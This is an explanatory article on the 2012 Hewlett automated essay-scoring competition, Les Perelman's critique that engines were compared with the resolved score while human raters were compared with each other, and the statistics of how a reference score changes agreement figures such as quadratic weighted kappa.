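# The resolved score in the Hewlett essay-scoring competition and the measured reliability of AI judges

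## What did the Hewlett competition compare?

Automated essay scoring is the grading of written work by software. A developer gives the program essays that people have already scored, and the program measures features of their language and structure and fits a rule that predicts the human score. Testing the program then requires new essays, a score to check its output against (the reference score), and an estimate of how well people do the same job.

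The best-known test of essay-scoring software took place in early 2012, in a competition called the Automated Student Assessment Prize. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American philanthropy, paid for it. Mark Shermis, then dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner of Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science contests, described the first part in a conference paper, *Contrasting State-of-the-Art Automated Scoring of Essays*. They reported that software scored essays about as people do. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, objected that they had measured the software and the humans against different things. He was already presenting this argument in 2013, and it appears in his *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024). Researchers who now use a large language model to grade texts (an LLM judge) also check it against human labels, and they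 too have to decide what to compare with what.

At the time of the competition, most states were rewriting their tests to fit the Common Core, a shared set of standards for English and mathematics, and essays cost far more to grade than multiple-choice questions. Two consortia of states, PARCC and Smarter Balanced, were building the new tests and backed the competition. Three states from each supplied the essays, as Robelen reported in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). In 2010, Smarter Balanced had hoped to have machines grade all of its writing. By March 2013, according to Inside Higher Ed, it had decided to leave 40 percent of the writing section to human scorers because the technology had developed more slowly than expected.

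### The essays and the engines

The six states supplied 22,029 essays in eight sets, one for each prompt (the task the students had to write on). Students in grades seven to ten wrote the essays, and trained raters had already scored them for the states. The organisers released 60 percent of the essays with their scores for developers to train their programs on, and split the rest evenly into two test sets. The published comparison used 4,343 test essays, with between 304 and 601 for each prompt.

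Nine scoring programs, or engines, took part. Eight came from commercial developers: the American Institutes for Research, CTB/McGraw-Hill, the Educational Testing Service, Measurement Incorporated, MetaMetrics, Pacific Metrics, Pearson Knowledge Technologies and Vantage Learning. The ninth was LightSIDE, from Carnegie Mellon University. Its developers had been working on software for student discussions and, as Quillen reported in *Study Supports Essay-Grading Technology* (2012), wanted to see whether their methods would also work on essays. According to a University of Akron press release, copied at Zeus News, the participants held more than 97 percent of the commercial market. The organisers removed the paragraph breaks from the essays, and the developers had three days to return whole-number scores.

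Some of the eight sets consisted of short responses to a reading rather than full essays. For set 2, students wrote a conventional argument, and raters gave each essay two separate scores, one for ideas, organisation, style and voice (2A) and one for grammar, spelling and punctuation (2B), so the eight sets produce nine rows of results. In sets 3 to 6, raters judged whether the student had understood the text, and a typical answer was a paragraph long. Students explained how the setting affects a cyclist in set 3 and why an author closes a story with a particular paragraph in set 4. In set 6, they described the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed eight that a student might mention.

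Kaggle ran a public contest in parallel, with 100,000 dollars in prizes. Entrants trained on the same eight sets and tried to predict the same official scores. A leader board on the contest's website was updated regularly, and entries were due to close on 30 April 2012. The training essays stayed online afterwards, and researchers still use them. *Exploring the Utilities of the Rationales from Large Language Models* (Jiao, Choi and Hua, 2025) used set 6 to test whether GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 support better scoring from the essay itself or from a written rationale about it. Scoring from the essay was generally better, as measured by quadratic weighted kappa (defined below). Some figures about current language models therefore still depend on how a state education department combined two raters' scores more than a decade ago.

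### How two raters became one score

H1 is the first rater's score and H2 is the second rater's. A student can receive only one official score, so each state had a fixed rule for deriving a single score from H1 and H2, called the resolved score (RS in the study's tables). The rules differed from set to set. The table lists them as Perelman describes them.

| Set | One rater's scale | Resolved scale | Mean length in words | How the state made the resolved score |
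|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–6 | 2–12 | over 360 | Sum of the two raters if equal or one point apart; otherwise a supervisor reread the essay |
| 2A | 1–6 | 1–6 | over 360 | First rater alone |
| 2B | 1–4 | 1–4 | over 360 | First rater alone |
| 3 | 0–3 | 0–3 | 99–173 | No higher-of-two rule in the written description; higher of two in the data |
| 4 | 0–3 | 0–3 | 99–173 | As set 3 |
| 5 | 0–4 | 0–4 | 99–173 | Higher of two |
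| 6 | 0–4 | 0–4 | 99–173 | Higher of two |
| 7 | 0–12 | 0–24 | 99–173 | Sum of the two raters, however far apart |
| 8 | 0–30 | 0–60 | over 360 | Apparently the sum, with a third rater deciding 17.7 percent of essays |

The lengths are given as ranges, and the averages for sets 3 to 7 all fall between 98.70 and 173.43 words. Perelman gives the resolved scale for set 8 as 0–30, but the mean resolved score in the test essays was 36.67, so the scale must be 0–60, the sum of two 0–30 ratings.

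Accounts conflict on how sets 3 and 4 were scored. The study's description of their scoring rules does not mention taking the higher score, but Perelman examined the training essays and found that the resolved score was the higher one whenever the raters differed. He also found that the raters never differed by more than a point and that no third rater appeared.

The test essays provide a separate check on whether the resolved score was the higher of the two raters' scores. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. So if the raters never differ by more than one point, the mean resolved score under a higher-of-two rule equals the average of the raters' means plus half the share of essays on which they disagreed. In set 3 the raters' means were 1.79 and 1.73, and they disagreed on 28 percent of essays, which gives 1.76 + 0.14 = 1.90, the same mean resolved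 score the study reports. In set 4 the sum is 1.39 + 0.12 = 1.51, which also matches the reported mean. Averaging the raters' scores, or using either rater alone, would have given set 3 a mean resolved score of at most 1.79. It seems safe to treat both as higher-of-two sets, despite the omission in the description.

The same sum is slightly too high for set 5 (2.54 against a reported 2.51) and set 6 (2.76 against 2.75), so the rule probably wasn't applied to a few essays in those sets. Perelman found two such cases among the training essays for set 5. In both, the raters were more than a point apart, and someone had presumably adjudicated. Sets 3 to 6 make up 55 percent of all the essays.

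### The measures of agreement

Shermis and Hamner reported several statistics for every engine. An example with eight imaginary essays, scored on a scale of 1 to 6, shows how the statistics differ. Grader A gives the essays 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Grader B gives them, in the same order, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4.

*Exact agreement* is the share of essays on which the two scores are identical. With $n$ essays and scores $x_i$ and $y_i$,

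$$p_o = \frac{\text{number of essays with } x_i = y_i}{n}.$$

A and B match on six essays out of eight, so exact agreement is 0.75. (The study also reported a looser version that counts scores one point apart as agreement. On a four-point scale nearly everyone passes that, human or machine, and the figure was often 0.99.)

Some matches happen by luck, and more of them when the scale is short or when graders bunch their scores in the middle. *Kappa* corrects for this:

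$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k q_k,$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of essays to which the first and the second grader give score $k$. The term $p_e$ is the exact agreement to expect if each grader kept the same mix of scores but dealt them out at random. A gives each of the scores 1 to 4 to a quarter of the essays, and B uses only those four scores, so $p_e$ is 0.25 and kappa is (0.75 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.67. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

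Kappa treats a miss by one point and a miss by five as equally bad. *Quadratic weighted kappa* charges each disagreement the square of its size. Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of essays that get $i$ from the first grader and $j$ from the second, and $E_{ij} = p_i q_j$ the share that chance would produce. Then

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

The top of the fraction is the average squared gap between the graders' scores, and the bottom is what that average would be if their scores were unrelated. A and B differ by one point on two of the eight essays, so the top is 2/8 = 0.25. Pairing their scores at random would give 2.0. Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25/2.0 = 0.875, which makes their agreement look much better than 0.67 does for the same essays.

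The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely one set of scores follows the other along a straight line:

$$r = \frac{s_{xy}}{s_x s_y},$$

with $s_{xy}$ the covariance (the average product of the two scores' distances from their own means) and $s_x$, $s_y$ the standard deviations. For A and B the covariance is 0.875 and the variances are 1.25 and 0.75, so $r$ is 0.90.

Quadratic weighted kappa and correlation are closely related, and a little algebra shows how. The average squared gap between two sets of scores always breaks up into

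$$s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2s_{xy} + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2,$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the graders' means and all averages divide by $n$. Under random pairing the covariance is zero, and what remains is $s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2$. Put the first expression over the second, subtract from one, and the result is

$$\kappa_w = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Check it on A and B, whose means are both 2.5: 2 × 0.875 / (1.25 + 0.75 + 0) = 0.875, as before.

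If B adds a point to every score, the correlation stays at 0.90, since B still ranks and spaces the essays in the same way. Quadratic weighted kappa drops to 1.75/3.0 = 0.58, because the last term in the denominator, the squared difference of means, is now 1. Exact agreement falls to one essay in eight, and plain kappa falls to −0.12. A grader who consistently scores higher or lower than the reference does worse on every measure except the correlation.

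Quadratic weighted kappa squares the offset, so a small offset lowers the grader's result only slightly. A higher-of-two rule raises the resolved score, and in sets 3 to 6 the raters' average was between 0.12 and 0.18 points below the mean resolved score. In the toy example, an offset of 0.18 would lower quadratic weighted kappa from 0.875 to 0.86. On a short whole-number scale, exact agreement and plain kappa penalize a one-point miss as much as a larger one.

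Testing specialists commonly treat 0.70 as the minimum for both quadratic weighted kappa and the correlation. They reason that a correlation of 0.70, squared, means the machine's scores account for about half the variation in the reference scores, though this argument strictly applies only to the correlation. Figures from scales of different lengths are not directly comparable. Perelman cites a 1996 paper by Brenner and Kliebsch, which found that quadratic weighted kappa tends to rise with the number of score points while plain kappa tends to fall. A quadratic weighted kappa of 0.75 on the four-point scale of set 3 therefore does not mean the same level of agreement as 0.75 on the long scale of set 8.

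### Machines against the resolved score, humans against each other

For every measure, Shermis and Hamner compared each engine's score with the resolved score. The baseline that the engines had to reach was the agreement between the two human scores, H1 and H2, which the tables label H1H2. So the machine and human figures on the same row have different references.

If the first rater gave an essay in set 5 a 2 and the second gave it a 3, the resolved score is 3. An engine that gives the essay a 3 is counted as matching exactly, while the two raters are counted as disagreeing. An engine that gives it a 2 is counted as wrong, even though a trained rater gave the same score. The effect of this asymmetry on a whole set of essays therefore depends on whether the engine has learned to favour the higher score, and the engines had thousands of resolved scores to learn from. The human raters had no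 reason to favour it, because they weren't asked to predict the higher of two scores.

The comparison depends on how each set's scores were resolved. In set 2 the resolved score is H1, so the second rater and the engines were measured against the same score, and their figures are directly comparable. In the sets with summed scores, the mismatch is different. The study's means for the individual raters in set 1 are 8.61 and 8.62, which are impossible on a scale that stops at 6, so Shermis and Hamner must have doubled each rater's score to put it on the resolved scale. Two raters therefore agreed exactly whenever they picked the same one of six values, while an engine had to match one of eleven totals, including the odd ones that arise only when the raters differ. This put the engines at a disadvantage, at least on exact agreement.

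Shermis and Hamner also reported each rater's agreement with the resolved score. In the essay sets where the resolved score was the higher of the two raters' scores, this agreement was well above the agreement between the raters. But except in the few adjudicated cases, the resolved score in those sets was one of the raters' own scores, so some of that agreement comes from comparing a rater's score with itself. Perelman regards comparing human raters with each other (H1H2) but machines with the resolved score as a bias that invalidates half the results. Shermis told Inside Higher Ed that the criticisms mostly did not add up.

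### The claim and how it travelled

Shermis presented the paper on 16 April 2012 at the annual meeting of the National Council on Measurement in Education. Its abstract reported that software could produce "scores similar to human scores" on longer written answers and did equally well on source-based and traditional writing. Shermis told a reporter that month that the engines did "remarkably well" at replicating the mean and standard deviation of the human readers, a remark Rebora quoted in *Could Automated Graders Help Writing Teachers?* (2012). A program could match both figures while giving the wrong scores to the wrong students, but the agreement measures rule that out.

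The publicity was bolder, and some of it came before the talk. The University of Akron announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy" and said the software was sometimes more reliable than human graders. The *New York Times* brought that wording to a wider public, according to eSchool News' *Facing a robo-grader?* (2012). Tom Vander Ark, a co-director of the study, said it "showed conclusively" that the systems were fast, accurate and cost-effective. Another co-director, Jaison Morgan, told *New Scientist* that the machines' marks were "statistically identical" to the human ones, although the paper contained no significance tests. Inside Higher Ed headlined its story "A Win for the Robo-Readers". Robelen wrote in Education Week that there was little, if any, difference in reliability and accuracy. A wire story, UPI's *Computer scoring of student work debated* (2012), stayed closer to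 the abstract and repeated its phrase about similar scores. The Hechinger Report later wrote that the research had "created a sensation" in education.

Jon Cohen, who ran the assessment programme at the American Institutes for Research, told Quillen that the claims "wander a bit too far from the shores of our data". The institutes' engine was among the nine. Bob Broad, a professor of English at Illinois State University, questioned the human scoring used in the comparison. In the National Council of Teachers of English's *Robo-Grading of Student Writing Is Fueled by New Study* (2012), Broad said the scorers had learned to skim for a few key items and so were "human readers trained to read like machines".

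Hardly any of the coverage mentioned the resolved score, and at least one careful reader of the charts misunderstood the comparison. The study's human benchmark was the two graders' agreement with each other. An explainer in Education Week (2012) recommended one of the study's figures as the best statistical comparison, but described its dark blue line as the reliability between the two human graders and the final grade, which would have been a like-for-like comparison with the engines.

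## Why do the critic and the study's author disagree about the resolved score?

Perelman's 2013 critique raised several objections besides the mismatched comparison. He called the lack of any definition of writing the study's most notable shortcoming, and then turned to the resolved score. But the objection about the resolved score doesn't depend on any view of what good writing is. If Shermis and Hamner held the software and the raters to different standards, their figures can't show that the two did equally well.

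### Two applicants for one job

Perelman explains the mismatch with an imaginary company that needs another essay reader and will hire the more reliable of two applicants. The company compares the first applicant's scores with those of a reader it already employs. It tells the second applicant in advance that it will compare his scores with the higher of two earlier readers' scores. He therefore chooses the higher score whenever he is wavering between two, is judged more reliable and gets the job. Perelman calls this "completely analogous" to what the study did in sets 3 to 6.

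The second applicant is graded against a different answer key and also knows how the company made it. Most of his advantage comes from that knowledge. If the company had not told him the rule, he would have lost credit each time he gave the lower of two defensible scores, and a key made from the higher scores might well have hurt him. So Perelman's argument works only if the engines had, in effect, learned the rule.

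They probably had, since a program fitted to scores that lean upward will lean upward too. The test essays bear this out, at least in part. In set 3 both raters' means were below 1.80, while all nine engines had means between 1.84 and 1.95. In set 5 the raters' means were 2.31 and 2.35, and the engines' ran from 2.44 to 2.54. Sets 4 and 6 are less clear, since at least one engine in each had a mean slightly below both raters'. (A higher mean shows only that an engine gave higher scores overall. It could still have raised the wrong essays.)

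Perelman also argues that much of the raters' disagreement wasn't really error, because quality varies continuously but raters have to give whole numbers. Suppose an essay's true score, the average it would receive from very many raters of the same kind, is 3.4. Two competent raters might give it 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4. In three of those four cases the higher-of-two rule produces a 4, although 3 is the nearest whole number. A split between 3 and 4 averages 3.5, which is closer to 3.4 than two matching 3s are. The human-human baseline therefore counts the split as a failure, even though the two scores together give a very good estimate of the essay's quality. This matters more for exact agreement than for quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a one-point split only slightly.

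His objection to quadratic weighted kappa itself is less convincing. Citing a 2005 paper by Sim and Wright, he says the statistic is meant for two autonomous raters, and the resolved score is not a rater. But the formula works for any two columns of scores, and a state could reasonably use it to measure how closely an engine reproduces official scores. The problem is how the result is described. In a 2013 case study, Shermis and three colleagues called it the "concordance between hand scores and machine scores", although a state's rule had already been applied to the hand scores.

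The original paper contains a similar slip. Shermis and Hamner wrote that every engine's mean in set 3 came within 0.10 of the human mean, but the figure they used as the human mean was the mean resolved score, 1.90. The two human raters' own means were 0.11 and 0.17 below that figure, so neither rater came within 0.10 of it.

Perelman would have preferred a method that he calls standard and credits to a 2010 study by McCurry. The researcher compares the engine with each of the two raters separately, instead of with the resolved score, and sets those figures beside the raters' agreement with each other. This would have been fair to the raters but somewhat hard on the engines in sets 3 to 6, because their developers had trained them to predict the higher of the two scores and they would now be tested against each rater's own score. Avoiding this mismatch would require engines trained on a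 single rater's scores.

### The score a state reports

Testing the engines against the resolved score makes practical sense. States report that score, so an engine that takes over a state's scoring has to reproduce it.

A state that takes the higher of two scores gives the student the benefit of the doubt. Under that policy, an engine that gives the lower score scores the student too low, even if one of the two raters agreed with it. If the organisers had averaged the raters' scores instead, they would have tested the engines against scores that no state had issued. From this point of view, an engine that tends to give higher scores is doing what a state would want it to do, and so is Perelman's second applicant.

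The raters' agreement with the resolved score would have been a poor human baseline, because the resolved score was derived from their scores. If the resolved score is the higher of the two, even two raters who disagreed on every essay would match it half the time, on average. The agreement between H1 and H2 is not inflated in this way. Perelman acknowledges that the raters' high agreement with the resolved score "could well be an artifact" of their contribution to it, and he relies instead on set 2, where the second rater's score did not contribute.

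The engines' target and the human baseline are each defensible separately, but a reader who sees the two figures in one row may subtract one from the other. That difference would be meaningful only if the human figure compared the resolved score with the score of a third rater, whose score had played no part in it. Shermis and Hamner reported no such figure for sets 3 to 6.

Perelman's second applicant is a third rater of this kind, an outsider whom the company compares with the higher of two scores that other people gave. The hiring process would be fair if the company used that key for both applicants and told them both about it. So the job example leads to the same missing measurement, which Perelman's critique doesn't estimate for sets 3 to 6 either.

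It isn't obvious whether a third rater should be told about the rule. A rater who didn't know the rule would score each essay on its merits and lose credit whenever the rule raised the resolved score. A rater who knew it could give higher scores, as the engines seem to have done. The uninformed rater is the more realistic picture of human scoring, since states don't ask their raters to guess the higher of two scores, but the informed rater is the closer match for a trained engine.

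The Joint Education Oversight Committee (2018), an Ohio legislative body, reviewed both men's papers and took a different view of the human-human baseline. States already judge a test question partly by whether human raters can agree on how to score the answers, and the committee asked why the agreement required between an engine and a human should be any higher or lower. This treats the human-human figure as a pass mark rather than a score to beat, which seems reasonable. But a pass mark has to be on the same scale as the result, and in sets 3 to 6 an engine could pass partly by learning the rule for resolving scores.

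### The vendors' conditions and the test data

Perelman took his critique to a convention of writing teachers in Las Vegas in March 2013, and Inside Higher Ed published both men's views the same day. Shermis accused Perelman of criticising from the sidelines. "We're at least doing some research", he said, adding that his critics seemed to be doing little of it. He conceded that he hadn't run a regression analysis. He had agreed not to, as one condition of testing the big companies' products, Pearson's and McGraw-Hill's among them. Anyone with the necessary skills, he added, could take the analysis further.

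In the published critique, Perelman described the condition more broadly, as ruling out regression "or any other statistical tests", and complained that the paper's methods section hadn't disclosed it. He cited the news report, which mentions only regression. He repeated the broader version in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (2017), a report on Australia's national school tests, where he also cited a 2016 chapter by Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang. Bennett held a research chair at the Educational Testing Service, one of the nine vendors. Shermis's remarks to the press don't establish the broader version, though it may well be right.

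The lack of tests matters because the study offered many chances for a lucky result. Nine engines, nine rows of results and five measures give 405 machine figures, some of which will be high by chance. Perelman compares this to rolling two dice: the chance of a double six is one in 36 on a single roll, but better than even over thirty rolls. He admits the analogy is loose, and the 405 figures are far from independent, since all five measures use the same scores. His warning applies mainly to claims that the best engine in some row beat the raters, and less to claims about the typical engine.

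Significance tests wouldn't have settled the argument over the resolved score, though, because they can't show whether two figures deserve comparison. They can show only that the gap between the figures is too large to be due to chance, and with enough essays, a gap caused by an unfair advantage will pass any such test.

It would have been more useful to have H1, H2, the resolved score and the engines' scores for every test essay, because other researchers could then have compared the engines with each rater separately. Perelman asked Shermis and Hamner to publish the test data. He also urged them to consider retracting every version of the study, or at least to answer his criticisms in print. Shermis replied through Inside Higher Ed that some of the data were already online and that an online competition had used them. Those data were the essays from Kaggle's public contest, which came with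 human scores but not the vendors' scores.

The research team later released the raw test scores for seven of the nine vendors, as Perelman acknowledged in 2017. The other two vendors refused, even though the data were anonymous. Perelman's second article on the study, from 2014, mentions a link to the raw data, so the complaint about access was largely out of date within about a year.

### The exchange in *Assessing Writing*

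Shermis published a later version of the study, *State-of-the-Art Automated Essay Scoring* (2014), in the journal *Assessing Writing*. Perelman's response and Shermis's reply appeared in the next two volumes. (Perelman disclosed in 2017 that he was on the journal's editorial board.) The central claim had changed since the 2012 abstract, which said that software could produce scores similar to human scores. In 2014 Shermis wrote that it could "consistently replicate the resolved scores of human raters in high-stakes assessment", which is more exact because it specifies which human scores the software can replicate. He ended the article with a fairly long list of limitations. Perelman answered in *When "the State of the Art" Is Counting Words* (2014) that the article's data, and the raw data to which it linked, did not support even this more exact claim.

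Perelman's second article was largely about essay length. Length matters to the use of resolved scores as a reference because an engine might match them by tracking something that raters reward only in part. The Joint Education Oversight Committee reproduced his main chart, which shows how much of the variation in scores is associated with word count. The figure is highest in set 5, at about 80 percent for the engines and just over 60 percent for the human raters. The committee wasn't sure that this was a defect. Longer answers often contain more evidence, and both humans and machines gave them higher scores.

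The gap between 60 and 80 percent may also have a statistical explanation. A rater's scores contain random error that no feature of the essay can predict, whereas an engine gives the same essay the same score every time. In set 5 the two raters' scores correlated at 0.75. On the usual assumptions, this means that about 75 percent of the variation in one rater's scores reflects differences in the essays' true scores, and the rest is error. If length accounts for 60 percent of the variation in a single rater's scores, it accounts for

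$$\frac{0.60}{0.75} = 0.80$$

of the variation in true scores. An engine that predicted true scores perfectly would therefore show about the same dependence on length as Perelman found. The sum assumes that his human figure refers to single raters. It also does nothing to answer his larger worry, that the official scores themselves reward length too much.

Shermis replied in *The Challenges of Emulating Human Behavior in Writing Assessment* (2014). Perelman later summarised the reply as disputing the importance of the resolved-score objection. In an interview with Kairos, an online journal of rhetoric and technology, Perelman recalled that the Chronicle of Higher Education had quoted Shermis in 2014 as saying that he never read anything Perelman wrote. Shermis's reply suggests that he had read at least some of it.

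Later accounts have often blurred the argument. Aull (2024), in *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing*, credits Perelman with showing that the study rounded automated scores to whole numbers in ways that favoured the machines. That keeps the rounding and leaves out the states' rule, which was what made rounding up pay. (Shermis and Hamner thought the whole-number requirement had, if anything, lowered the engines' correlations.)

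A more serious error appeared in a 2015 report from ACARA, Australia's school curriculum and testing authority. It said that every engine in the Hewlett study had agreed with human markers more closely than the two markers agreed with each other. Perelman disproved this with the figures for MetaMetrics' engine, the weakest of the nine. It fell below the human-human baseline on all four measures in every essay set, except for two measures in set 8. He used the same mismatched comparison he had criticized in 2013, but it was legitimate here because the engine still fell below the baseline in sets 3 to 6, where the mismatch should have helped it.

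### The official score and the quality of the essay

A third-rater comparison would mostly settle which human figure is the right baseline, but not what the engines should be predicting. Perelman gave his view on that most clearly in *Response to the letter from the Dr. Jack R. Smith* (2016), a letter about Maryland's plans for machine scoring. He wrote that valid machine scores must correlate with those of expert readers, and that the people who score state tests are not experts. Pearson had advertised for graduates in any field at 12 dollars an hour and expected them to read 20 to 30 essays an hour, or one every two to three minutes. A third rater hired in the same way would be no closer to Perelman's standard. In his view, an engine could match the official scores perfectly and still be a poor judge of writing.

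Shermis partly agrees with Perelman. In a passage from the 2014 article that Perelman quotes with approval, Shermis warned that a model can match human scores for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Such a prediction, "accurate as it may be", would not justify using the model in a test. His advice was also more modest than the publicity of 2012. He recommended the best engines as second readers for high-stakes tests, and possibly as first readers where less was at stake, pending further studies of validity. He seems to regard agreement with the official score as necessary but not sufficient, while Perelman doubts that it means much when the official score comes from hurried, inexpert readers.

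The two disagreements mostly concern different essays. In sets 3 to 6, where the higher-of-two rule applied, the raters were judging whether students had understood a passage. Perelman accepts that machines appear to score short answers for content fairly accurately, but he objects to the unequal comparison in these sets. Writing quality is at issue in sets 1, 2, 7 and 8, and the state did not simply take the higher score in any of those.

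## How does the choice of reference change an agreement figure?

An engine can agree with a resolved score more closely than two humans agree with each other for several reasons other than judging essays better. Combining two raters' scores cancels some of their random error, which makes the result easier to predict. Taking the higher of the two scores raises the reference score, and a program trained on such scores learns to give higher scores. A program also gives the same essay the same score every time, whereas human scores vary. The debate over the Hewlett study has mostly treated these effects as one advantage, but they should be separated because a third human rater would benefit from the reduced error as much as a machine would. The study doesn't report how closely such a rater would agree with the resolved score, but a little algebra gives a rough estimate.

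### Averaging two raters

Suppose two raters' scores have the same mean, a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. A grader, human or machine, correlates at $m$ with either rater alone. Averaging the two raters leaves the grader's covariance with the reference unchanged, but it shrinks the reference's variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\right) = \frac{1+1+2\rho}{4} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

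A correlation is a covariance divided by the standard deviations, so the grader's correlation with the average is

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}} = m\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

The sum of two scores is twice their average, and doubling a score doesn't affect a correlation, so the same formula covers sums.

A third human rater comparable to the first two would correlate with each of them as well as they correlate with each other, so $m = \rho$. If that correlation is 0.75, the third rater's correlation with their average is 0.75 × 1.069 = 0.80. An engine that reaches 0.80 against the average has therefore matched a human rater, even though its figure is 0.05 higher than the correlation between the two humans.

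In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) derived the same result from true-score theory, where a measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true scores rather than random error. A grader with the same amount of error as one human should correlate with the reference at $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_Y}$, where $\rho_1$ is the reliability of one rater and $\rho_Y$ is the reliability of the average. For two raters, $\rho_1$ is $\rho$ and $\rho_Y$ is $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, which gives the formula above. Uto calls this value the human-like ceiling.

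The gain is larger when the raters agree less. A baseline of 0.90 becomes 0.92 for a third human, and a baseline of 0.50 becomes 0.58. A collection of essays by English learners comes close to the second case. Two raters from a pool of 26 scored each essay on six traits. Uto found that, averaged over the traits, the quadratic weighted kappa between the raters was 0.50 and the human-like ceiling was 0.58. A scoring model built on BERT, an older language model, reached 0.54. It beat the human-human baseline on five of the six traits, which would usually count as better-than-human scoring, but fell short of the human-like ceiling, the corrected standard, on all six.

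Simulated data can test the formula because the true scores are known. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, generated 10,000 true scores and simulated human raters who added random error and rounded to a whole number from 1 to 6. They compared a single set of machine scores with the average of two raters, using pairs with different levels of agreement. The machine's correlation with the average was 0.69 when the raters correlated at about 0.40 with each other, and 0.86 when they correlated at about 0.80. Machines of that quality correlated at 0.91 with the true scores. From that figure, the formula predicts the same 0.69 and 0.86, so rounding to six points did not noticeably reduce its accuracy.

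Subtracting the human-human figure doesn't remove the problem. In the same simulation, the machine scores never changed, but the machine's lead over the human-human baseline ranged from 0.05 to 0.30 and was largest where the humans were least reliable.

ACARA's *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* (2015) includes a technical report on the scoring engine PEG by its vendor, Measurement Incorporated, one of the Hewlett competitors. The company compared the engine and a second reader against the same standard, the first reader's score. Across ten scoring criteria, the engine's quadratic weighted kappa averaged 0.017 higher than the second reader's. The company added that the engine's results improved further when the standard was the average of the two readers' scores. The formula predicts this improvement for any grader, including another human.

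A summed reference favours the engines over the human-human baseline on correlation and quadratic weighted kappa, because the engines are compared with a summed score, which is less noisy than a single rater's score. Perelman wrote that in the Hewlett sets with summed or single scores, the resolved score "does not bias the results against the human readers". He was right about the mean scores, which he was discussing.

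### Taking the higher of two

By adding half the gap between two scores to their average, the higher-of-two rule raises the mean by an amount written here as $\delta$. Finch (2019), in *Moments of Maximum*, gives the results for normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The higher of the two, $M$, has

$$E(M) = \delta = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}, \qquad E(M^2) = 1,$$

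and so its variance is $1 - (1-\rho)/\pi$. At a correlation of 0.75 the upward shift is 0.28 standard deviations and the variance is 0.92. The variance of the average was 0.875, so the higher-of-two rule removes less noise than averaging does.

The rest of the derivation is a new calculation. If a grader correlates equally with both raters and all the scores are jointly normal, the size of the gap between the raters is unrelated to the grader's score. The half-gap then adds nothing to the covariance, which is still $m$ times the grader's standard deviation, and

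$$r_{\text{high}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1-(1-\rho)/\pi}}.$$

When $m$ and $\rho$ are both 0.75, this is 0.78. A third human is again above the baseline, but by less than when the reference is the average.

The upward shift affects quadratic weighted kappa but not the correlation. For a third human who doesn't know the rule, the human's variance is 1, the reference's variance is $1-\delta^2$ and the squared difference of means is $\delta^2$. The formula given earlier then yields

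$$\kappa_w = \frac{2m}{1 + (1-\delta^2) + \delta^2} = m.$$

The loss from the shift exactly cancels the gain from the reduced noise, so an ordinary third human should get a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.75 against the higher of two human scores, the same as against one colleague. For this measure and this kind of reference, the agreement between H1 and H2 is therefore a good estimate of what an uninformed third rater would have achieved. This counts in favour of Shermis and Hamner's baseline, though neither side seems to have raised it.

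A trained engine can avoid the loss. If it is no better than a human at ranking essays but adds $\delta$ to its scores, the squared difference of means vanishes and its quadratic weighted kappa is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.75}{2 - 0.0796} = 0.78.$$

Learning the rule therefore adds about 0.03 in this example. That is less than Perelman's job-applicant story might suggest, and less than the 0.05 that a summed reference adds for any grader who scores as well as a human. Exact agreement is more sensitive to the rule.

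### A grader whose scores never vary

Perelman's essay with a true score of 3.4 is a good place to see this. He listed the four likely pairs of scores without saying how likely each one was. Suppose that each rater gives the essay a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, which makes the average 3.4. Two raters agree with probability

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52.$$

The higher of their scores is 3 only if both give a 3, which happens 36 percent of the time. It is 4 the other 64 percent. A third rater who scores as they do matches the higher score with probability

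$$0.6 \times 0.36 + 0.4 \times 0.64 = 0.47.$$

The table gives these results beside those of two machines that always return the same answer. All are new calculations.

| Grader | Matches one rater | Matches the higher of two |
|---|---|---|
| Another human | 52% | 47% |
| Machine that always answers 3 | 60% | 36% |
| Machine that always answers 4 | 40% | 64% |

A study designed like Hewlett's would report 64 percent agreement for the machine and 52 percent for the humans, a gap of 12 points. Eight of those points come from the machine's consistency. When the reference is a single rater, a machine that always gives the most likely score matches it 60 percent of the time, while a human whose scores vary matches it 52 percent of the time, even though the machine has no more information about the essay than the human does.

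The other four points come from the change of reference, and the machine gains them only by switching its answer from 3 to 4. If it had kept answering 3, it would have matched 36 percent of the time. The human rater loses five points from the same change, so the gap in a like-for-like comparison is 17 points instead of 12.

The human's loss depends on the choice of 3.4 as the true score, so it does not hold in general. If the true score were 3.6, a third rater would match the higher score 57 percent of the time, five points above the baseline. Because each pair consists of a higher and a lower score, a third rater's rates of agreement with the two must average out to the ordinary human-human agreement. The higher score is harder to match than the lower one when an essay's true score is just below a half point, and easier when it is just above.

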